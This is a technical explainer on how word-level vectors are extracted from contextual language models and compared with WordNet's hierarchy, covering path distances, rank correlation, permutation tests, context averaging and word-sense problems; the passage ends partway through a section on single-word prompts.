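# Extracting word-level vectors from contextual language models for comparison with taxonomies

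## What is compared when word vectors are set against a taxonomy

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, that represents a word in a computer program. A taxonomy represents concepts as places in a tree, with more general concepts higher up, so *owl* comes under *bird*, and *bird* under *animal*. Researchers compare the two to find out to what extent a program that has learned from text alone arranges words the way lexicographers arrange concepts. They mostly compare distances. If *owl* is closer to *bird* than to *poppy* in both the vectors and the tree, the two agree on those pairs. A correlation coefficient can summarize the agreement over thousands of pairs.

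Comparing older word vectors with a taxonomy is fairly simple, since each word has exactly one vector. A modern language model, however, computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, while WordNet, the taxonomy used in most of this research, gives each concept one fixed place. Researchers must first turn a word's many vectors into one, and different ways of doing so can give different results.

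### Static embeddings and contextual activations

A static embedding gives each word one vector, which is the same in every text. The best-known methods are word2vec (Mikolov et al., 2013) and GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). Both learn from how often words appear near one another (co-occurrence). Word2vec, in its common form, starts with random vectors and moves a window of a few words through a large body of text. At each position, training raises the inner product (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add) between the vectors of the middle word and its neighbours, and lowers it between the vectors of the middle word and a few words drawn at random. GloVe first counts all the co-occurrences, then fits vectors whose inner products, plus a constant for each word, approximate the logarithms of the counts.

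What word2vec approximates in this way has a simple formula. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, recall the result that its inner products approach, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of two words:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together in a window, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. If *bird* and *fish* occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is about 1.39. Words that occur near the same words get similar vectors, and the distributional hypothesis is that such words also tend to have similar meanings. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2006) gives the example of *bug* and *insect*, which both occur with *crawl*, *squash* and *woods*.

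A contextual language model such as BERT or GPT-2 represents a word differently depending on its context. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. The model looks up an input vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. A contextual activation is the vector for one occurrence of a token at one layer. *Plant* has different activations in a sentence about watering and a sentence about car production, and within each sentence its activation differs from layer to layer. In GPT-type models, information passes only from left to right, so later words don't affect a word's activation.

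*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) lists 9,984 numbers for a single token in the smaller version of BERT across all layers. These form thirteen vectors of 768 numbers each, for one word in one sentence. The paper's word2vec and GloVe models give each word a single vector of 300 numbers, so there is no layer or sentence to choose.

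### Synsets, hypernyms and path distance

WordNet is a hand-made lexical database of English. Its nodes are synsets, each of which represents one sense and groups the words that can express it, such as *car* and *automobile*. An is-a link connects each noun synset to a more general one, its hypernym, and following these links upward always leads to the root, *entity*. The path distance between two synsets is the number of is-a links on the shortest route between them.

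Nava and Wyart illustrate their work with a small tree that is convenient here too. *Organism* stands at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, *flower* and *tree* under *plant*, *bird* and *fish* under *animal*. Its path distances are:

| | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| plant | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
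| animal | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| flower | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| tree | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| bird | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| fish | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The path from *flower* to *fish* goes up through *plant* to *organism*, then down through *animal*, which makes four links. The real WordNet is not a tree, because some synsets have more than one hypernym. Nava and Wyart make it a tree by keeping only the hypernym furthest below the root for each synset. They also remove synsets they have no suitable word for and attach each remaining synset to its nearest surviving ancestor, so one link in their tree may represent several in WordNet.

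Counting links goes back to Rada and colleagues' 1989 work on a medical vocabulary. According to *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022), they argued that the count behaves as a true distance because, for instance, it is symmetric and a detour through a third concept never makes the route shorter. Later authors turned the count into similarity scores, and *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020) lists the basic ones. Path similarity is 1/l, where l is the path length. Leacock–Chodorow similarity is −log(l/2D), where D is the greatest depth of the taxonomy. Wu–Palmer similarity is 2d(h)/(d(a) + d(b)), where d is the depth of a synset and h is the deepest hypernym that synsets a and b share.

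*Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods* rightly treats the Leacock–Chodorow formula as link counting with a logarithm applied. Mohammad and Hirst present it as a correction for the fact that links near the bottom of the hierarchy cover less ground than links near the top, which should make *sports car* and *car* closer than *transport* and *instrumentation*. But both pairs get the same score, because they are each one link apart and D is the same for every pair. Wu–Palmer does distinguish between pairs at different depths. In the small tree, *plant*–*animal* and *bird*–*fish* are both two links apart, but with depth counted in links from the root, the Wu–Palmer score is 0 for *plant*–*animal* and 0.5 for *bird*–*fish*.

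Path distance has a weakness: it counts every link as one, however much the links differ in semantic distance. Resnik (2011), in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, contrasts the tiny step from *rabbit ears* to *television antenna* with the enormous one from *phytoplankton* to *living thing*. He also compared link counting with people's ratings of 28 noun pairs and found a correlation of 0.66, while individual raters reached 0.90. A measure based on how often the shared hypernym's words occur in text reached 0.79. The sample is small and the WordNet version is old, but on those pairs, vectors that exactly reproduced the average human rating would correlate with path distance at only 0.66. A modest correlation with WordNet therefore doesn't by itself show that the vectors are poor.

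### From two sets of distances to one number

The researcher begins with a list of nouns and decides which synset each noun stands for. The researcher then reduces the model's activations for each noun to one word-level vector, a step that word2vec and GloVe don't require. Next, the researcher computes the distance between each pair of vectors, looks up the path distance between the corresponding synsets, and correlates the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists use the same procedure to compare brain recordings with models and call it representational similarity analysis. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) explains that one of the two sets of distances may come from a theory instead of a measurement. Path distances in a taxonomy are theoretical in this sense.

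The usual distance between word vectors is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To correlate these distances with distances in the taxonomy, most researchers use Spearman's ρ, which correlates the ranks of the values. It ranges from −1 to 1. Using only ranks is appropriate because nobody expects words four links apart in the taxonomy to have vectors exactly twice as far apart as words two links apart.

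Here are six of the 21 pairs in the small tree, with invented cosines. Pairs that tie share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Path distance | Rank | Invented cosine | Cosine distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal–bird | 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3 |
| plant–tree | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 |
| bird–fish | 2 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| flower–tree | 2 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| plant–fish | 3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6 |
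| flower–fish | 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5 |

The mean rank is 3.5 in both columns. The products of each pair's two deviations from 3.5 sum to 11.5. The squared deviations sum to 16.5 for the path ranks and 17.5 for the cosine ranks, so ρ = 11.5/√(16.5 × 17.5) ≈ 0.68. The invented vectors separate plants from animals well enough, but ρ is lower because *bird* lies nearer to *fish* than to *animal*. The highest possible ρ for these six pairs is 0.97 rather than 1, because some path distances tie and cosines rarely do.

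Because ρ depends only on order, path distance, 1/l and the Leacock–Chodorow score all give a correlation of the same size, with the sign reversed for the similarity scores. Wu–Palmer can give a correlation of a different size. Computing a separate correlation for each word, instead of a single overall one, shows which concepts fit the taxonomy badly. *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) does this with vectors for 1,000 image classes. For each class, it ranks the other 999, and it reports the full distribution of correlations, which are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

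Several choices about the word vectors can affect the result. The input text may be many sentences that contain the word, the word alone, or one fixed sentence into which every word is inserted. If the tokenizer splits a word, the researcher has to combine the vectors of the pieces (subword pooling), and may average them or keep only the last. The researcher also chooses a layer and decides whether to correct for anisotropy, the tendency of raw activations to point in similar directions, which distorts their cosines. The distance measure matters too. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the cosine follows similarity of meaning, while a rank correlation between two vectors' coordinates also picks up looser association. Finally, the researcher needs a rule for handling word senses. A trained probe, which learns a transformation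 of the vectors from WordNet examples, goes beyond this plain comparison.

In a control experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Nava and Wyart fed in each word alone, capitalized ("Animal", "Sea Turtle"). They took the last token's activation at the middle layer and subtracted the mean over all words. They did not tune the layer or the prompt, which matters because trying every layer and reporting the best one partly selects for luck.

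### Senses on one side, spellings on the other

WordNet measures distances between senses, but a word-level vector covers every sense of a spelling. WordNet lists *crane* under both birds and machines, while the word has only one static embedding, which mixes the two senses in proportion to their use in the training text. An average over many contextual activations has the same defect. Mohammad and Hirst give the example of *play* and *actor*, which are close when *play* means a drama. They take children's recreation to be the predominant sense of *play*, so a measure computed from all uses of the word puts the pair too far apart.

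One remedy is to keep only nouns with a single sense. The WordNet 3.0 documentation, in the copy that Ubuntu hosts, counts 101,863 such nouns out of 117,798. The other 15,935 have 2.79 senses on average and include many everyday words. Removing them would eliminate *plant*, *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*, leaving little of the seven-node tree. Nava and Wyart use a less strict filter. For each pairing of a word with a synset, they compute the share of the word's recorded uses that have that sense, and for each synset they keep the word with the highest share. They start with 17,566 nouns, each a single token for Gemma, and end up with 11,735 pairs of synset and word. The vocabulary stays large, but the vectors still reflect some of the words' other senses.

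One option is to use the first sense WordNet lists for each noun, which is normally the most frequent. This keeps every noun and needs no further work, but it fails when the first sense is not the one meant in the word list. For example, the first noun sense of *plant* in WordNet 3.0 is the factory, so this rule places *plant* far from *flower* in the hierarchy. The most frequent sense in WordNet's sample may also differ from the most frequent sense in the text a model learned from.

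A third rule takes the shortest distance over all combinations of senses. Resnik applies the similarity version, which takes the highest similarity, to *doctor* and *nurse*. *Doctor* may be a physician or a holder of a Ph.D., and *nurse* a hospital nurse or a nanny. The two medical senses share the category *health professional* (similarity 8.84), while every other combination shares nothing more specific than *person* (2.01), so the rule uses 8.84. People seem to judge in the same way. Mohammad and Hirst think it reasonable to assume that raters who see *bank* and *interest* have the closest senses in mind. But the rule can also select rare senses. Resnik's *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* found *tobacco* more similar to *horse* than to *alcohol*, because *horse* is also slang for heroin, and tobacco and heroin both count as narcotics. This puts *tobacco*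 near *horse*, and *horse* is near *donkey*, yet *tobacco* remains far from *donkey*. Angles between fixed vectors can reproduce such a pattern only up to a point, because the angle between two vectors is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third.

Contextual models can produce a separate vector for each sense of a word, which static embeddings cannot. To get these vectors, Aspillaga and colleagues take sentences from WordNet's definitions, in which annotators have marked the synset that each word expresses, and read the activation of the marked word. Each vector depends on one sampled sentence of dictionary prose. The comparison also puts word2vec and GloVe at a disadvantage, because they still have one vector per spelling.

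Even with a perfect choice of senses, vector distances and taxonomy distances measure different things. Resnik notes that cars are more closely related to gasoline than to bicycles, but more similar to bicycles. Is-a paths measure only similarity. Co-occurrence also places related words such as *doctor* and *scalpel*, or *strawberry* and *cream*, close together, and this closeness counts as an error when the vectors are compared with a taxonomy.

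### Testing significance by shuffling the labels

With n nouns there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 nouns yield 499,500 distances. These distances are not independent, because each vector is used in 999 of them. In the small tree, an odd vector for *fish* affects six of the 21 pairs. The textbook significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, so almost any trace of agreement would pass it here.

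Researchers use a permutation test instead. They leave the distances in both tables unchanged, shuffle which word goes with which vector, and compute ρ again. Repeating this many times (1,000 in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026)) gives the range of correlations that arises when words and vectors are matched by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose correlation is at least as high as that for the true labels. Each shuffle must move whole words by permuting the rows and columns of a table together, as *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) does. Shuffling individual entries would destroy the dependence among them that the test is meant to preserve, and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) avoids it because it creates an "implausibly easy null".

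Seven words can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Eight of these orders leave all path distances in the small tree unchanged, such as those that swap *bird* with *fish* or the whole plant branch with the animal branch. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 8/5,040, or about 0.0016, however good the vectors are.

The result also depends on which words are shuffled. Nava and Wyart, who test many small trees cut from WordNet, shuffle in two ways. The first exchanges vectors across the whole vocabulary, so a tree of organisms may receive the vectors of tools and emotions, and the true vectors can fit the tree better merely because biological words resemble one another. The second removes that advantage by exchanging vectors only among the words of the same tree, so that the true order is compared with other arrangements of the same vectors.

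## Averaging over many contexts, tested against human similarity ratings

The most common way to get one vector per word from a contextual model is to average the word's activations over many sentences. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) established the usual version of this method in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*. They wanted to examine BERT and similar models with tools that were built for word2vec and GloVe and need a single vector per word. To check how much meaning the new vectors kept, they tested them against human ratings of word similarity. Later researchers have confirmed that averaging works better than feeding in the word alone, but they have changed which sentences and layers they average over.

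### Two pooling steps

The reduction starts with subword pooling, which handles one sentence at a time. If the tokenizer splits word w into k pieces, a layer produces k vectors for w in sentence c, and a function f merges them:

v(w, c) = f(v₁, …, vₖ), where f is min, max, mean or last

Min and max take the smallest or largest value of each coordinate, mean averages the vectors, and last keeps only the final piece. Context combination then merges the results from n sentences:

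v(w) = g(v(w, c₁), …, v(w, cₙ)), where g is min, max or mean

Suppose a tokenizer splits *sapling* into two pieces, with vectors (2, 0) and (4, 2) in one sentence. Their mean is (3, 1). If the pooled vector in a second sentence is (1, 3), the mean over both sentences is (2, 2). If we instead take the maximum in each dimension at both steps, the first sentence gives (4, 2) and, with the second sentence's vector still (1, 3), the final vector is (4, 3).

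Bommasani and colleagues also tried giving the model each word alone, which they call "decontextualized" input. They considered this unnatural because the word had probably never appeared alone in the training data. They kept all of these options free of trained parameters so that any structure in the final vectors would come from the language model.

The mean worked best at both steps, in every model they tried. They don't explain why, but with min or max, a single odd sentence can set a coordinate, and the more sentences a word has, the more extreme its values become. Common words would therefore differ from rare ones for reasons unrelated to meaning.

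Averaging the pieces of a word can also produce misleading neighbours. In *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) found that the nearest neighbours of *saint* among such averages included *stob* and *strontianite*, which have nothing to do with saints but contain the piece *st*.

### Scores on four sets of ratings

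The test used four standard collections of word pairs rated by people: RG65 (65 noun pairs), WS353 (353 pairs), SimLex-999 (999 pairs) and SimVerb-3500 (3,500 verb pairs). Together they contain 4,917 pairs and 2,005 different words. For each collection, Bommasani and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ between the human ratings and the cosines of the word vectors. They took their sentences from English Wikipedia and tested nine sets of pretrained weights: two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They call the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT BERT-12 and BERT-24, and number the input layer 0.

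The researchers give the number of contexts as a total for all 2,005 words, so 10,000 contexts average about five per word, 100,000 about 50, and a million about 500. The real numbers are very uneven because the researchers drew sentences at random from those that contained any of the words, which gave common words far more contexts than rare ones. If a word appeared in no sentence, they used its isolated-word vector.

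The table gives ρ, with the best-performing layer in brackets.

| Vectors | Contexts | Average per word | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | | | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | | | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| BERT-12 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.517 (1) | 0.683 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) |
| BERT-12 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
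| BERT-12 | 1,000,000 | 499 | 0.724 (1) | 0.705 (1) | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) |
| BERT-24 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| BERT-24 | 1,000,000 | 499 | 0.777 (2) | 0.730 (6) | 0.524 (15) | 0.428 (10) |

With a million contexts, both BERT models beat word2vec and GloVe on all four collections. Word2vec was trained on about 100 billion words of news, GloVe on 6 billion tokens, and BERT on 3.3 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours BERT in one respect, because they picked the best layer for each collection using the same ratings that produced the score. They therefore also report scores for a single layer used on all four collections. Layer 6 of BERT-24, with 500,000 contexts, still beat word2vec and GloVe on every collection (0.749, 0.728, 0.512 and 0.406), although it was the best-scoring layer on two of them. Layer 1 of BERT-12 scored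 below word2vec on verbs (0.355 against 0.364).

The RG65 result is uncertain because the dataset has only 65 pairs. A rough 95% interval around 0.777 runs from 0.65 to 0.86, which includes word2vec's 0.679. The SimLex-999 result is more certain, since the interval around 0.524 runs from about 0.48 to 0.57 and excludes word2vec's 0.442.

Other models generally did worse than BERT, and their ranking did not match their reputations. With 100,000 contexts, GPT-2 reached only 0.516 on RG65 in its 12-layer version and 0.533 in its 24-layer version, far below both static embeddings. Both versions were slightly ahead of word2vec on SimLex-999 and behind it on the other three collections. RoBERTa, which its developers presented as an improvement on BERT, did not reliably beat it. DistilBERT beat BERT-12, the model it imitates, on three of the four collections. XLNet-24 had the highest score on SimLex-999,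 0.587 with a million contexts. A claim that contextual vectors beat word2vec on such tests therefore needs to name the model. These scores come from raw cosines, uncorrected for anisotropy, which is particularly strong in GPT-2.

### Why more sentences help, and why later layers catch up

The gain from extra sentences follows from the variance of a mean. Let μ be a word's average activation over all the sentences in which it might occur, and let σ² be the average squared distance of a single activation from μ. If the n sentences in the sample are independent draws, the sample average x̄ misses μ by

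E‖x̄ − μ‖² = σ²/n

Going from 5 to 500 sentences makes this squared error a hundred times smaller.

Cosines suffer from the error in two ways. It moves each word in a random direction, which can reverse the order of pairs with similar cosines. It also makes the averaged vectors too long, since E‖x̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²/n. The inner product of two different words' averages has no such excess, because their errors are independent. The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths, so it comes out too low, roughly by the factor

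1 / √[(1 + r₁/n₁)(1 + r₂/n₂)], where r = σ²/‖μ‖² for each word

If r and n were the same for every word, all cosines would shrink equally and their ranks would not change. But in Bommasani and colleagues' experiment, n depends on how common the word is, so rare words look less similar to everything else than they should.

The same formula explains the bracketed layers in the table. Suppose r is 1 in an early layer and 9 in a late one. With five sentences per word, the factor is 0.83 in the early layer and 0.36 in the late one. With 500 sentences, it is above 0.98 in both. Extra sentences help the late layer much more, so it eventually overtakes the early one if its true averages fit human ratings better. Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern. For BERT-24 on SimLex-999, the best layer was 1 with 100,000 contexts, 6 with 500,000 and 15 with a million. For RoBERTa-24, it was layer 0 up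 to 100,000 contexts and layer 18 from 500,000 onwards.

Independent evidence supports the assumption that activations vary more in later layers. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. After he adjusted for anisotropy, this average fell towards the upper layers in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. Function words such as *the* and *of* varied the most. They have few senses, so he attributes this variation to the range of contexts in which they appear.

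Some of the improvement from using more contexts must have a cause other than the influence of surrounding words. On RG65, RoBERTa-12 scored best at layer 0 with any number of contexts, and its score there rose from 0.572 with 10,000 contexts to 0.676 with a million, even though surrounding words have not yet influenced the vectors at that layer. The score may have risen because of averaging over the word's positions in the sentence, which the input vectors also encode, or because fewer words had to use the isolated-word vector. Having fewer of these substitutions may also explain part of BERT-12's jump on RG65 from 0.517 with 10,000 contexts to 0.698 with 100,000.

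The variance argument also doesn't explain why μ should match human ratings. Bommasani and colleagues leave this open, though they suggest that averaging may counteract anisotropy. That can be only part of the answer, because a component that all words share remains in every μ after averaging.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, remove leftover noise without needing more sentences. They divide the sentences at random into two halves, compute averages in each half, and take the inner product of the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. They use this method to measure components of word representations rather than word similarity. But the inner product of a word's two half-averages estimates ‖μ‖² without the extra σ²/n, so the same method could correct the lengths in a cosine when some words have few sentences.

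### How many sentences are enough

A few dozen sentences per word seem to be enough for most purposes. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) built vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in each of six languages, using BERT models trained on one language or on many. They compared vectors from isolated words with averages over 10 and 100 sentences. Averages were better than isolated words in all their tasks, and 100 sentences were consistently but only marginally better than 10. This agrees with the formula, since averaging over ten independent sentences removes 90% of the squared error of a single one.

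*Where meaning lives* (2026), a comparison of extraction methods, uses 50 contexts because pilot tests showed diminishing returns beyond that. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) likewise reports that the scores of averaged vectors level off as the corpus grows. That paper promotes a competing method, but this finding fits the other results. Computing the averaged vectors for its 2,005 test words took about three days with 12-layer models and five with 24-layer ones.

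Vulić and colleagues also left out the special tokens that BERT adds at the beginning and end of its input, because including them in the average lowered the scores. They then averaged across layers. With isolated-word input, the average of all layers up to the sixth reached a mean ρ of 0.561 with similarity ratings, while the average of the top six layers reached 0.218. They recommend averaging several lower layers instead of choosing one. Li and colleagues could not confirm this for BERT-large on tasks that required sorting nouns into categories, where a single well-chosen layer, usually between layers 8 and 10, did about as well.

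### One vector and the variance it leaves out

Ethayarajh also reported a result that seems to count against the whole approach. He wanted to know how well any single vector could stand for all of a word's activations. He took sentences from the SemEval text similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and arranged each word's activations in a matrix. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of that matrix, from largest to smallest, his "maximum explainable variance" is

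MEV = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much of the variation in a word's contextual vectors lies along one direction, the first principal component. He subtracted the same share for randomly chosen words to adjust for anisotropy. The adjusted share averaged below 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and he concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual activations.

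Yet in the same paper he used the first principal components as word vectors, and those from BERT's first layer did well. They scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, against 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, a method related to word2vec that also uses parts of words. They beat GloVe on seven of nine benchmarks and FastText on six. GPT-2's vectors did badly again, scoring 0.174 on SimLex-999. The absolute scores are not comparable with those of Bommasani and colleagues, whose GloVe vectors scored 0.371 on the same collection.

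The two findings are compatible because MEV concerns single occurrences, while similarity ratings are used to test averages. If we take the 5% literally, so that μ accounts for only 5% of the squared length of a typical activation, then r is 19 and a single activation is a very poor estimate of μ. In an average over 50 sentences, however, μ accounts for 1/(1 + 19/50), or 72%, of the squared length, and over 500 sentences it accounts for 96%. The average loses information about individual sentences, so it still can't reproduce what the model computes in a particular one, but ranking pairs of words doesn't require that information.

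It is also doubtful that the 5% means this. By the printed formula, MEV can hardly be lower than the average cosine between a word's occurrences. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, but Ethayarajh reports an unadjusted MEV of around 30%. The numbers would make more sense if the software subtracted each word's mean before computing the variance. MEV would then describe the shape of the scatter around μ, not how well μ represents the word.

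### Which sentences to average

Random sampling treats all mentions of a word alike, though some reveal much more about its meaning than others. Li and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence about the "banana equivalent dose", an informal unit of radiation exposure. The sentence contributes to the vector for *banana* but doesn't convey anything that bananas share with other fruit.

To remedy this, they first replace the noun with BERT's mask symbol and take the final-layer activation at that position, which encodes the model's guess about the missing word. The vector then reflects what the sentence reveals about the noun rather than its spelling, and nouns split into several pieces need no subword pooling. They collect up to 500 such vectors per noun and find each vector's nearest neighbours among the vectors of all nouns. If every neighbour belongs to the same noun, they discard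 the vector as too idiosyncratic. They then average each noun's remaining vectors. The filter removed, for example, a mention of *lamb* from the title "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and one of *pineapple* from the name of an Australian tourist attraction.

They tested the averages on WordNet's supersenses, 25 broad categories of nouns such as person, animal and plant. For each category they trained a linear classifier and measured how highly it ranked the true members, using mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. Unmasked averages from BERT-large scored 45.6, below the 53.2 of skip-gram, the common form of word2vec. Masking accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score to 66.5, and the filter raised it to 67.8. Masking also shifted nearest neighbours towards words of the same kind. Those of *austrian*, for example, changed from *austria* and *vienna* to *slovak*, *czech* and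 *dutch*.

Balancing the topics of the sentences can also help. In *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection*, Wang, Bouraoui and colleagues (2021) point out that many mentions of bananas on Wikipedia concern farming and export, not the fact that bananas are yellow and sweet. They sorted Wikipedia articles into 25 topics with a statistical topic model. For each word, they chose up to six topics that together covered most of its mentions and took 100 sentences from each. Their comparison vectors used a similar number of sentences, 500 chosen at random.

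On WordNet supersenses, plain averages of BERT-large's topic-specific vectors reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 60.3 without masking and 60.6 with it. Skip-gram scored 55.6, and all the randomly sampled averages scored lower. The researchers also let a classifier learn a weight for each topic, but this did not consistently beat equal weights. They conclude that the benefit comes mostly from the more varied sentences.

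The two studies disagree about random sampling. Both used BERT-large and averaged masked final-layer activations from 500 random mentions in the same version of Wikipedia. Li and colleagues found that this beat skip-gram on supersenses by a wide margin, while Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than skip-gram. The studies used different word lists and classifiers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers are a handicap when a classifier has few training examples. But even with the masked vectors reduced to 300 numbers, random sampling scored 48.4 on supersenses, still well below skip-gram. The ranking of contextual and static vectors on a WordNet task can evidently depend on details of the evaluation that are unrelated to extraction.

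### Words with several senses

More random sentences reduce noise, but they do not separate senses. If a share p of a word's sentences uses sense A and the rest use sense B, the average approaches

μ = p·μ_A + (1 − p)·μ_B

however many sentences the researcher adds. Imagine that μ_A and μ_B have length 1 and stand at right angles. With an even split, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. With a split of 80 to 20, it has a cosine of 0.97 with the common sense and 0.24 with the rare one. If the taxonomy comparison uses the rare sense, the word is then almost certain to be in the wrong place. Changing the mix of sentences changes p, so topic balancing can shift a word from one sense towards another.

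Grammatical class causes a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues accept any sentence that contains the spelling, so *walk* gets an average of its noun and verb uses. Houghton and colleagues studied six pretrained models and found a component specific to each combination of word and class, such as *walk* as a verb. This component grew across the layers. For comparisons with WordNet's noun hierarchy, it may therefore be better to sample only sentences in which the word is a noun, particularly when using later layers.

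Another approach is to keep several vectors per word. Chronis and Erk (2020), as summarized by Wang and colleagues, cluster a word's activations and compute similarities from the resulting set of vectors, called a multi-prototype representation. The topic-specific vectors of Wang and colleagues can serve the same purpose. Their vector for *port* in articles about buildings and railways has *harbor* and *dock* as neighbours, the one for software and radio has *gateway* and *router*, and the one for games and novels has *remake*. But the division doesn't always follow senses, since *sky* also gets separate vectors for mythology, landscape and physics, though it means much the same in all of them.

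When each word has several vectors, the researcher needs a rule for comparing two words. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021), which works with topic-sensitive static embeddings, tries the similarity of the nearest pair of vectors, the similarity of the two words' means, and a version with weighted means. Taking the nearest pair is the counterpart of taking the shortest path over all combinations of senses in WordNet, and it suits comparisons that use the shortest path on the taxonomy side. However, each cluster contains only some of the sentences, so its average is noisier, and a word with many clusters is more likely to be close to another word by accident. Using only the largest cluster avoids the second problem, but Li and colleagues found that it performed poorly in early tests and was very slow to compute.

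### From similarity ratings to a taxonomy

Similarity ratings are a reasonable way to compare versions of the same method. They show that averaging preserves a good deal of word meaning, and that means work better than minima or maxima. They are weaker evidence about taxonomic structure. Of the 4,917 pairs that Bommasani and colleagues used, 3,500 are verb pairs, which can't test the noun hierarchy. WS353 ratings reflect relatedness as well as similarity, so vectors that place *doctor* near *scalpel* may score higher on it but lower against WordNet.

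SimLex-999 is stricter about relatedness, but it conflicts with a taxonomy in another way. Its raters were told to give antonyms low scores, so *winter* and *summer* count as dissimilar, although both are directly under *season* in WordNet. Li and colleagues listed the pairs for which their filtered vectors and the human ratings differed most. The pairs that were close in the vectors but far apart in the ratings were mostly antonyms or co-hyponyms (words under the same hypernym), such as *dog* and *cat*. Many of these would also be close in a taxonomy. The vectors placed some hypernym pairs, such as *violin* and *instrument*, too far apart by the standards of both the ratings and a taxonomy.

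The two kinds of test can even rank methods in opposite orders. These are results of Li and colleagues for BERT-large, with ρ computed on the nouns in SimLex-999:

| Vectors | SimLex nouns (ρ) | WordNet supersenses (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.437 | 42.4 |
| Skip-gram | 0.409 | 53.2 |
| Average without masking, last layer | 0.587 | 45.6 |
| Average with masking | 0.410 | 66.5 |
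| Average with masking and filter | 0.426 | 67.8 |

Unmasked averages clearly match human ratings best, but they are clearly worse than masked averages at recovering WordNet's categories. The supersense test uses a trained classifier and only 25 broad groups, so it doesn't measure distances in the tree. Still, choosing an extraction method by its SimLex-999 score would have meant rejecting the one that fits these categories best.

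Vectors that correlate with human ratings may not correlate with path distance. Suppose that, on one set of pairs, vectors correlate with human ratings at 0.524 (BERT-24's result on SimLex-999) and those ratings correlate with path distance at 0.66 (the strength Resnik found on his 28 pairs). The correlation between the vectors and path distance could then lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99.

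## Single words and short prompts as input: controlled comparisons

Averaging requires a corpus and many passes through the model for every word. A researcher can avoid the corpus and use only one pass per word by giving the model the word alone (isolated-word input) or by inserting every word into the same short sentence (a template prompt). Small choices, such as whether a special token comes before the word, can determine whether the resulting vectors are usable.

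### Reading a vector from a single pass

A tokenizer may split a word into pieces, such as *sapling* into *sap* and *ling*. Many tokenizers also add special tokens. BERT's puts a start marker before the text and an end marker after it, while GPT-2's adds neither by default. The model then computes activations for all the tokens, and the researcher reads the word's vectors from a chosen layer. *Comparing in context* (2022), a study of similarity measures, averages BERT's vectors for the word's pieces and leaves out the markers.

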